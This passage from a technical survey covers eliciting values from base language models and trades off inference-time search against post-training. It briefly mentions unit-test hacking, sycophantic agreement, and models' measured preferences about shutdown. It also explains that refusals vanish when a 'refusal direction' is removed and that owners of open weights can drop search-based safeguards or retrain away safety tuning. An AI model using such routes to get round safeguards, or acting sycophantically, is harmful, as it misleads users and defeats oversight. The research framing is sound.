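where $I$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$, usually 50 to begin with, sets how much predictability matters. To predict a label, the program puts the other labelled statements into the prompt as examples.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
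3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on the checks for a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice. With invented probabilities and $\alpha = 50$, the scores might be as follows.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | Contradictions | Score |
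|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The last row wins although it is absurd, because a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them as it goes:

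1. Give a few statements, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the base model finds more likely, given the others.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, then return to step 2.

The setting $T$ falls from 10 towards 0.01, so the program becomes stricter over time. It can also relabel earlier statements, which lets it recover from a bad start.

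The researchers then trained Llama 3 base models on the labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares the results with those from training on reference labels and from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS is an older method that searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite answers to contradictory statements.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Reference labels |
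|---|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging whether answers are true (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM could beat the reference labels on Alpaca because each label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM can find what a base model associates with "better", but not a personal preference that nobody has described to it. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

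*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists ICM alongside Karan and Du's power sampler as a way to improve accuracy without outside labels. It proves that making a model's answers cohere works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. If a model has learned a popular misconception, its labels can be coherent but wrong.

### How much of this is due to ICM?

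Simpler methods recover most of the same ability. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave base models a few examples with random labels. This produced 53% to 93% of the improvement that many correctly labelled examples gave over no examples. The models could not learn from random labels which answers were right, but they learned from the examples what kind of question they were answering. Using the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions produced 83% to 100% of the improvement.

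They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, which is worse than guessing. They also found that the consistency rule in the TruthfulQA test used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, so some information about those labels leaked into the search. The evidence that base models can recognise good answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular algorithm.

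A base model may also fail to use its knowledge when a program prompts it in the wrong way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested models on scoring texts against written criteria. A base model with 12 billion weights failed the study's basic check on all three tasks, while its instruction-tuned version passed. A smaller base model gave only scores of zero and ten. Base models seem to do much better on true-or-false questions with examples than on scoring from instructions.

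### Moral judgments without moral labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers. One item is about whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They used four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. ICM's labels agreed with the human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, without examples, Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than guessing, and Llama-3.1-70B was correct about 75% of the time.

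Results on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides moral questions by ethical theory, were less even. Alizadeh and colleagues report these improvements:

| Kind of question | Base model | Asked directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Duties and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
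| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. But their example only compares how pleasant two afternoons of playing with a younger brother were. He giggled during one, and the other tired him out enough that he napped without whining. Some of the difficulty may come from predicting how people rate small differences in pleasure.

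They also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. The base models made errors on 11.97% of statements when asked directly, chat models on 9.85%, and ICM on 4.1%. ICM rewards labels that predict one another, so it probably pushes a model to give the same answer about a right for every group. Fewer errors are still an improvement, but they may reflect this pressure as much as a hidden commitment to equality. Some statements describe the world as it is, such as the claim that a group's reputation is attacked arbitrarily. A model that answers "true" could be reporting an injustice instead of approving of it. All the models made fewer errors on statements about what rights people should have.

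These experiments measure knowledge of people's judgments. Norm Bank is meant to record what participants thought, not to set a standard of what is right. Someone can predict such judgments accurately without sharing them. A model can use the knowledge that most people consider an act cruel to avoid cruelty or to write a convincing villain.

The knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo-2-32B's training data for text matching the model's moral answers in English. Of the matching documents, 96.4% were in pretraining data and 2.8% were in post-training data. However, we would expect most matches to come from pretraining data because there is so much more of it, and a match does not prove that a document caused the answer.

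### What base models tend to say

Refusals are more direct evidence of a tendency. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. The researchers used greedy decoding and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

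The researchers then looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity on 32 harmful requests and on 32 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding it to a base model's activity raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing it almost eliminated refusals, even when the direction came from the chat version. Post-training apparently strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

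A base model's tendencies can also appear in its choice of single words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, the Llama 3.2 3B base model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma 2 2B base model did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed across 27 negatively worded versions, such as questions about the worst thing ever. A general habit of using certain words more often would not explain that reversal.

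Reward models inherit the difference because developers usually make them from language models. Among ten leading reward models, those based on Gemma averaged five communion words and no agency words in their ten highest-scoring answers, while those based on Llama averaged about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of both families on identical data. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Roughly 100,000 preferences removed most of it, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained even then. In guided decoding, the reward model may therefore steer the search by tendencies from its own base model as well as by the preferences in its training data.

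### How easily training changes these tendencies

The stances models take in longer answers can change quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, gave four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question throughout post-training, and GPT-4o rated each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

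Training on example conversations caused most of the change in the model's positions. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on conversations with ChatGPT raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first 9% of training. With another set of examples, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. Later training on preferences usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in the data expressed similar positions. One algorithm still raised support on climate-change questions by 27 points.

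The stances Bhatia and colleagues studied were easier to change than the word associations Christian and colleagues measured. This may be partly because Bhatia's team trained models to write whole answers, while Christian's team trained reward models only to compare answers. A developer can therefore change how a model discusses immigration without removing every difference it inherited from pretraining.

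Some undesirable tendencies also begin in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components involved in agreeing with a user's wrong answer were already present in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Post-training hardly changed the components that retrieve the answer, but it strengthened the ones that carry the user's stated opinion. A base model's tendencies do not alone determine those of the chat model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Llama much more willing to put a person's own wishes above cultural norms, changed Qwen less in the same direction, and left Mistral strict about those norms.

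### Is there a stable preference?

Standard opinion surveys work badly on base models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave three base models multiple-choice survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had chosen different answers. Every model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. This shows a preference for the number 1, and Liu and colleagues declined to interpret the answers as values.

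Unfinished sentences suit base models better. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures preferences with openings such as "My favorite animal is the" and averages each animal's probability over 50 such openings. This avoids option numbers and tests some changes of wording. But the result might reflect what people who write such sentences usually say rather than anything the model favours.

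The evidence is contested even for models that answer questions properly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases from training. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested whether such findings hold when the question format changes. Hung asked eight post-trained models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats. After excluding three models with too many unusable answers, Hung found that about 88% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of a model's preferences would need about 38 formats. A single prompt is not enough to show that a base model has a stable preference.

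The most relevant test of a base model measures choices between two invented zones that have no meaning of their own. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Berg and Kaiser had models write passages about both zones. They also extracted a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes text about pleasant states from text about unpleasant ones. As each model reread its passages, they added the pleasant or unpleasant version of this pattern only during those about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was identical in every condition. In five of seven post-trained models, the pleasant pattern made the model more likely to choose that zone, and the unpleasant pattern made it less likely.

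The effect was nearly absent in the OLMo-2-32B base model, small after training on example answers, and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. This suggests that the link between an internal state and a choice came largely from post-training, at least in this model. The effect was about as strong when the passages described someone else's visit, so the models seem to have treated the zone as good or bad in general rather than as somewhere they had enjoyed or disliked themselves. The base model may also have been worse at understanding the request to choose, so the test does not rule out every kind of stable preference in base models, though it does not support any.

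### A model of many speakers

A base model imitates many kinds of speaker, so its answer depends on who it predicts is speaking. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one commenter observed that a base model would expect fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". In a further test reported there, Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. Neither figure is a better measure of the model's own refusal rate than the other.

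One reply is that the mixture of speakers is itself a property of the model. Llama and Gemma differed consistently over many versions of a question, even though both can imitate people who value love or freedom. In another example, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of chat models that separates the usual assistant from other characters. Adding this direction to the activity of the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models changed how they continued openings such as "My job is to". They described more therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Helpful characters evidently exist in base models before post-training makes one of them the default.

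This reply supports the claim that the model has a tendency researchers can measure over a stated set of prompts. A stable preference would have to persist when the speaker changes, or at least belong to something other than the speaker. Finding a helpful character among many others does not show that the base model favours being helpful.

### Reversing the criterion

The same search can usually be used for the opposite aim. In RAIN, a program could give +1 to text that the model judges harmful and −1 to text it judges harmless. The search would then favour harmful text, though the model's judgments would be just as accurate. In the ICM example, replacing "harmless" with "harmful" in all four statements should make the opposite labels fit best. Finding harmless responses this way therefore does not show that the model prefers them, unless finding harmful ones would be harder.

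If one kind of response is easier to find than another, that can be evidence that the model tends to produce it. In Li and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 30B gave harmless responses 82.2% of the time. If that rate were the same for every question and the scorer were perfect, a program would need 1.2 samples on average to find a harmless response and 5.6 to find a harmful one. Returning only harmless responses would shift the output distribution by 0.20 nats, compared with 1.73 for only harmful ones. The model tended towards harmless text on these prompts, but a modest search could overcome that tendency.

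The problem is especially clear in CCS, whose objective does not specify which of two opposite answers means "true". Wen and colleagues therefore report the accuracy of whichever direction works better. Consistency can divide statements into two groups, but a search needs another way to choose which group to favour. ICM makes that choice using the wording of the task and what the model has learned about the usual meaning of those words.

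However, the distinction most prominent to a base model can override the criterion a person asks for. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods on political statements that varied independently in accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy. On news comments, they tended to detect toxicity instead of the quality named in the prompt. Sorting statements into left and right does not mean that the model favours either side.

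Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to choose the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended. Post-training also depends on people's choices, so search shares this weakness with it. But because people choose the criterion, a base model's success at following it is poor evidence that the model would have chosen it.

### How pure is a base model?

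Recent base models may have learned some assistant behaviour from pretraining data. According to Qwen2's technical report, quoted in the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, its developers used earlier Qwen models to generate pretraining text and added instruction data. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Web pages collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can also contain chatbot conversations. A model trained on such text still fits the usual definition of a base model, but it may refuse because it is imitating a chatbot that someone else trained to refuse.

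Older models help separate these influences. The original LLaMA 7B was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, and under steering it often replied that it did not understand or could not help. Removing the refusal direction stopped refusals in the newer Gemma and Qwen models, but not in LLaMA. Pythia-12B, trained on a different pre-ChatGPT dataset, also refused some requests. Ordinary text evidently contains enough refusals for a model to learn to refuse, though the polished refusals of newer base models may come more from chatbot text.

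The older models also support part of the case for recognition. RAIN's strongest result on harmful requests came from LLaMA 30B, from the same early family as LLaMA 7B, so the model's ability to judge harm probably did not depend on text from ChatGPT. The evidence on moral judgments is less clear, because all four base models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested came out after ChatGPT. Running the same test on Pythia or the original LLaMA models would help show how much of this moral knowledge came from ordinary human writing.

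## When can search replace training?

A developer who wants good responses from a base model can search for them at every request, or train the model so that ordinary samples are better. The developer pays for training once, while search adds to the cost of every response, so which is cheaper depends mostly on how many responses people will need.

### The break-even point

If training costs $C$, and search raises the cost of a response from $c$ to $mc$, training becomes cheaper after

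$$N^* = \frac{C}{(m-1)\,c}$$

responses. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to decide when it pays to collect examples from a stronger model.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on its own best responses, which took about seven hours on eight GPUs, or 203,000 GPU-seconds. Single responses from the trained model had an average reward of 2.29. Best-of-8 sampling from the model before this training scored 2.48, so the two options are roughly similar in quality. If an ordinary response takes one GPU-second (an invented figure), best-of-8 adds seven GPU-seconds each time, and training uses less total compute after about 29,000 responses. If a response took only a tenth of a GPU-second, the figure would be 290,000.

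Best-of-8 would use as much compute as training after a month at 1,000 responses a day, but only after 28 years at 20 a week. Changing preferences also favor search, because the count of responses starts again with each retraining. With 500 responses a day and a new policy every month, best-of-8 would use about 29 GPU-hours per policy, compared with 56 for retraining. Both options may need a new reward model, but *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-n needs nothing else. A search that uses less compute raises the threshold. It would be near 68,000 responses for RAIN, which uses about four times the compute of ordinary generation, and near 25,000 for power sampling, which uses about nine times.

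Developers rarely know in advance how many responses they will need. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new service will need 200,000 responses and a 90% chance that it will need 1,000. The expected number is 20,900, so training at the start loses money on average. Developers could avoid most of that loss by searching first and training only if demand turns out to be high.

The 29,000 figure also includes the cost of only one successful training run. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) shows how much failed and exploratory runs can add. It compares a small model trained to extract facts from radiology reports with a hosted commercial model, and does not involve search. One training run and its data cost about \$6, which the savings from using the small model would cover over three years at 900 reports a year. Including all 20 experimental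 runs raised the cost to about \$72 and the break-even volume to 10,500 reports a year.

Theory offers some guidance on quality as well as cost. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* finds, in its simplified model, that extra computation helps more in search than in training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. Search's advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compares search and training for generating strings of bits. Training on good examples works better for long responses if the model can represent the right predictor exactly. If it can't, which method does better depends on how the model falls short.

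### Training on selected samples

Search can also produce the data for training. RAFT repeats three steps:

1. Draw $K$ responses to each of about 2,000 prompts.
2. Keep the response to each prompt that the reward model scores highest.
3. Train the model to imitate those responses, then start again with the updated model.

| Model and method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before RAFT, one sample | 0.77 |
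| Before RAFT, best-of-8 | 2.48 |
| Before RAFT, best-of-32 | 3.43 |
| After RAFT with $K = 8$, one sample | 2.14 |
| After RAFT with $K = 32$, one sample | 2.29 |
| After standard reinforcement learning, one sample | 2.08 |

With $K = 8$, a single sample from the trained model kept about 80% of the improvement that best-of-8 gave. With $K = 32$, it kept only 57% of the larger improvement from best-of-32. Going from 8 to 32 candidates added 0.95 to the reward from search but only 0.15 to the reward after training.

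The same reward model selected the training data and scored the results, so human judgments are a useful check. In 100 comparisons with one version of the reinforcement-learning model, people preferred RAFT's response 66 times and the other model's 14 times. Against another version, the split was 44 to 32.

The LLaMA model had already learned from preferred responses before RAFT began, but Dong and colleagues also tried GPT-Neo-2.7B, a true base model. Training on its own selected samples raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.21, and training on samples selected from the LLaMA model raised it to 0.74. A developer can therefore search with one large model and train several smaller ones on the results, though the smaller models then learn from more than their own best responses.

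According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta generated candidate responses only with its 70-billion-weight chat model and trained the smaller chat models on the best ones. At first, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before it. The third version became worse at writing rhyming lines, and Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure with 10 to 30 candidates per prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls the technique one of the most widely used in preference training and one of the least documented.

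### Training a model to match best-of-n

Imitating the winners uses only one response in $n$. Later methods also use the ranking of the others, because the ranking determines the best-of-n distribution. As in the earlier calculation of KL divergence, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by about $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. For $n = 8$, a response of median quality becomes one-sixteenth as likely, and one at the 95th percentile becomes 5.6 times as likely. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this distribution is also the target of guided decoding, $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, when the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Reinforcement learning can therefore target the best-of-n distribution.

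BOND trains a model on two signals at once. The model imitates best-of-n winners, and it also gets a reward for its own responses based on their percentile. Imitation alone can leave the model giving too much probability to mediocre responses, while the reward alone can reduce it to a few kinds of response. In a summarisation test, an equal mixture of the two brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution, as measured by KL divergence in both directions.

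A large $n$ would make this training take a lot of compute, so BOND works in rounds and never compares more than a few responses at a time. Best-of-2 sampling from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as best-of-4 sampling from the original, and ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. But the reward model is no more accurate than before, so too many rounds will lead to over-optimisation, just as too many samples would. Google used a version of BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 chat models.

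Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, train on the best and the worst of eight responses. In the best-of-n distribution, the log-odds of the best response over the worst are higher than in the base distribution by an average of

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

or about 18 nats for $n = 8$. BoNBoN trains the model to widen the gap by this amount. A model could do so by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one fell further, and in practice the probability then tended to move to very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this by also training the model to imitate the best response.

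The win rate was about 85% with one sample, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for real best-of-8. Other training methods reached similar win rates, but some nearly doubled the length of the responses. Imitating the winners alone gave only a marginal improvement, whereas RAFT succeeded, possibly because it drew new samples from the updated model in every round.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results for BoNBoN. In its summarisation test, BoNBoN did well at low temperatures, but at 0.75 and above its average reward fell close to or below that of the starting model. The paper's own method came closest to real best-of-100, which still did better at every temperature. In one published example, the starting model's summary scored 3.1, the trained model's 6.8 and the best-of-100 summary 9.2. These methods can therefore recover much of the benefit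 of search while generating only one sample per request. After training, however, the developer cannot change the scorer or use more computation on a difficult request without searching or training again.

### Training a model that will be searched

A developer can also train the model and keep the search, but then the model with the best average response may not be the best one to train. Suppose model A always gives a response at the 80th percentile of the base model's output, while model B gives a top response half the time and a 40th-percentile response the other half. A is better on average, but best-of-4 sampling from B returns a top response 15 times in 16.

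Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove that for any search method there is an altered reward with which ordinary reinforcement learning produces the best model to search. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Replace each score with its percentile $u$ among 100 responses from the starting model to the same prompt.
2. Transform the percentile to suit the search. For best-of-4, they use $e^{10u}$.
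3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the transformed reward.

The transformation makes the top few percentiles count for far more than the rest. Model A would get an average reward of about 3,000 and model B about 11,000, so training would favour B. In tests on PaLM 2 models already trained on example answers, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries than with the best competing method. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained for best-of-n generally learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and that the variety matters more as $n$ grows.

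The same approach can defend against an attacker who searches for harmful output by sending a harmful request many times and keeping the worst answer. For this purpose, Balashankar and colleagues used $-e^{-10u}$, which penalises the lowest percentiles most, and improved the win rate of the worst of four responses by up to 5%.

### A safeguard outside the weights

Sessa and colleagues describe best-of-n as changing the inference procedure, not the weights. This matters when search is used for safety. RAIN made LLaMA 30B's responses much safer, but anyone who has the weights can run them without RAIN, which removes the whole improvement. Doing so requires no skill or data, and it takes less computation than running the model with RAIN.

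Unlike search, post-training changes the weights, so every copy of the model keeps its effects. But further training can undo them, as it had for the chat models in Ganon and colleagues' safety test. This takes some data, computation and knowledge, which will stop a casual user but not a determined one. For a model with public weights, post-training is therefore a somewhat stronger safeguard than search, though neither is secure. *Llama 2* advises developers to deploy its models only after significant safety tuning, partly because Meta had left some unpleasant material in the pretraining data.

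When a model runs only on its developer's servers, users can't skip the search or retrain the model, and the developer can correct a search criterion without changing the weights. The main weakness is that the search protects only the requests that pass through it. An internal tool that calls the model directly, or a thief who copies the weights, gets an unprotected base model.

Search and post-training can also work together as safeguards, since search may still help after someone has undone the post-training. In Ganon and colleagues' test, RAIN helped the Mistral model in this way, but only partly. A developer who wants to build the benefits of search into the weights can train on its results, as RAFT and BOND do, although further training could remove those benefits too.

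### What search needs in practice

Some kinds of search need more access to the model than others.

| Method | What the program needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n with an outside scorer | Complete responses |
| Blockwise search, QAlign | The ability to continue a given beginning |
| RAIN, power sampling | The same, and the probabilities of the text it writes |
| ARGS | The most likely next tokens and their probabilities, at every step |

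A commercial service that returns only finished text allows best-of-n but not power sampling. Access to a base model is a bigger obstacle, since as of 2026 outsiders generally have to use open families such as Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo. Someone who only wants a good answer will often do better searching a stronger, post-trained model.

Search is too slow for some uses, because with best-of-n the user sees nothing until the program has scored every candidate. Stopping early can shorten the wait. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) draws candidates in small batches and stops when one is good enough. Its threshold changes as it samples, because with a fixed threshold each extra candidate on a difficult prompt is another chance to accept a bad response. Developers can set the method to favour either reliability or speed. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025)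 also argues for using different amounts of computation on different prompts. If stopping early cut the average from eight samples to three, the break-even point in the earlier example would rise from 29,000 responses to about 100,000.

Search is best suited to tasks where a program can check the answers and each success is worth a lot, such as writing difficult code or a mathematical proof. It also suits rare tasks, criteria that change often, and experiments on what a model learned in pretraining, where changing the weights would spoil the measurement. It is a poor fit for a busy chat service with stable policies, which would soon pass the break-even point and whose users expect a reply within seconds.
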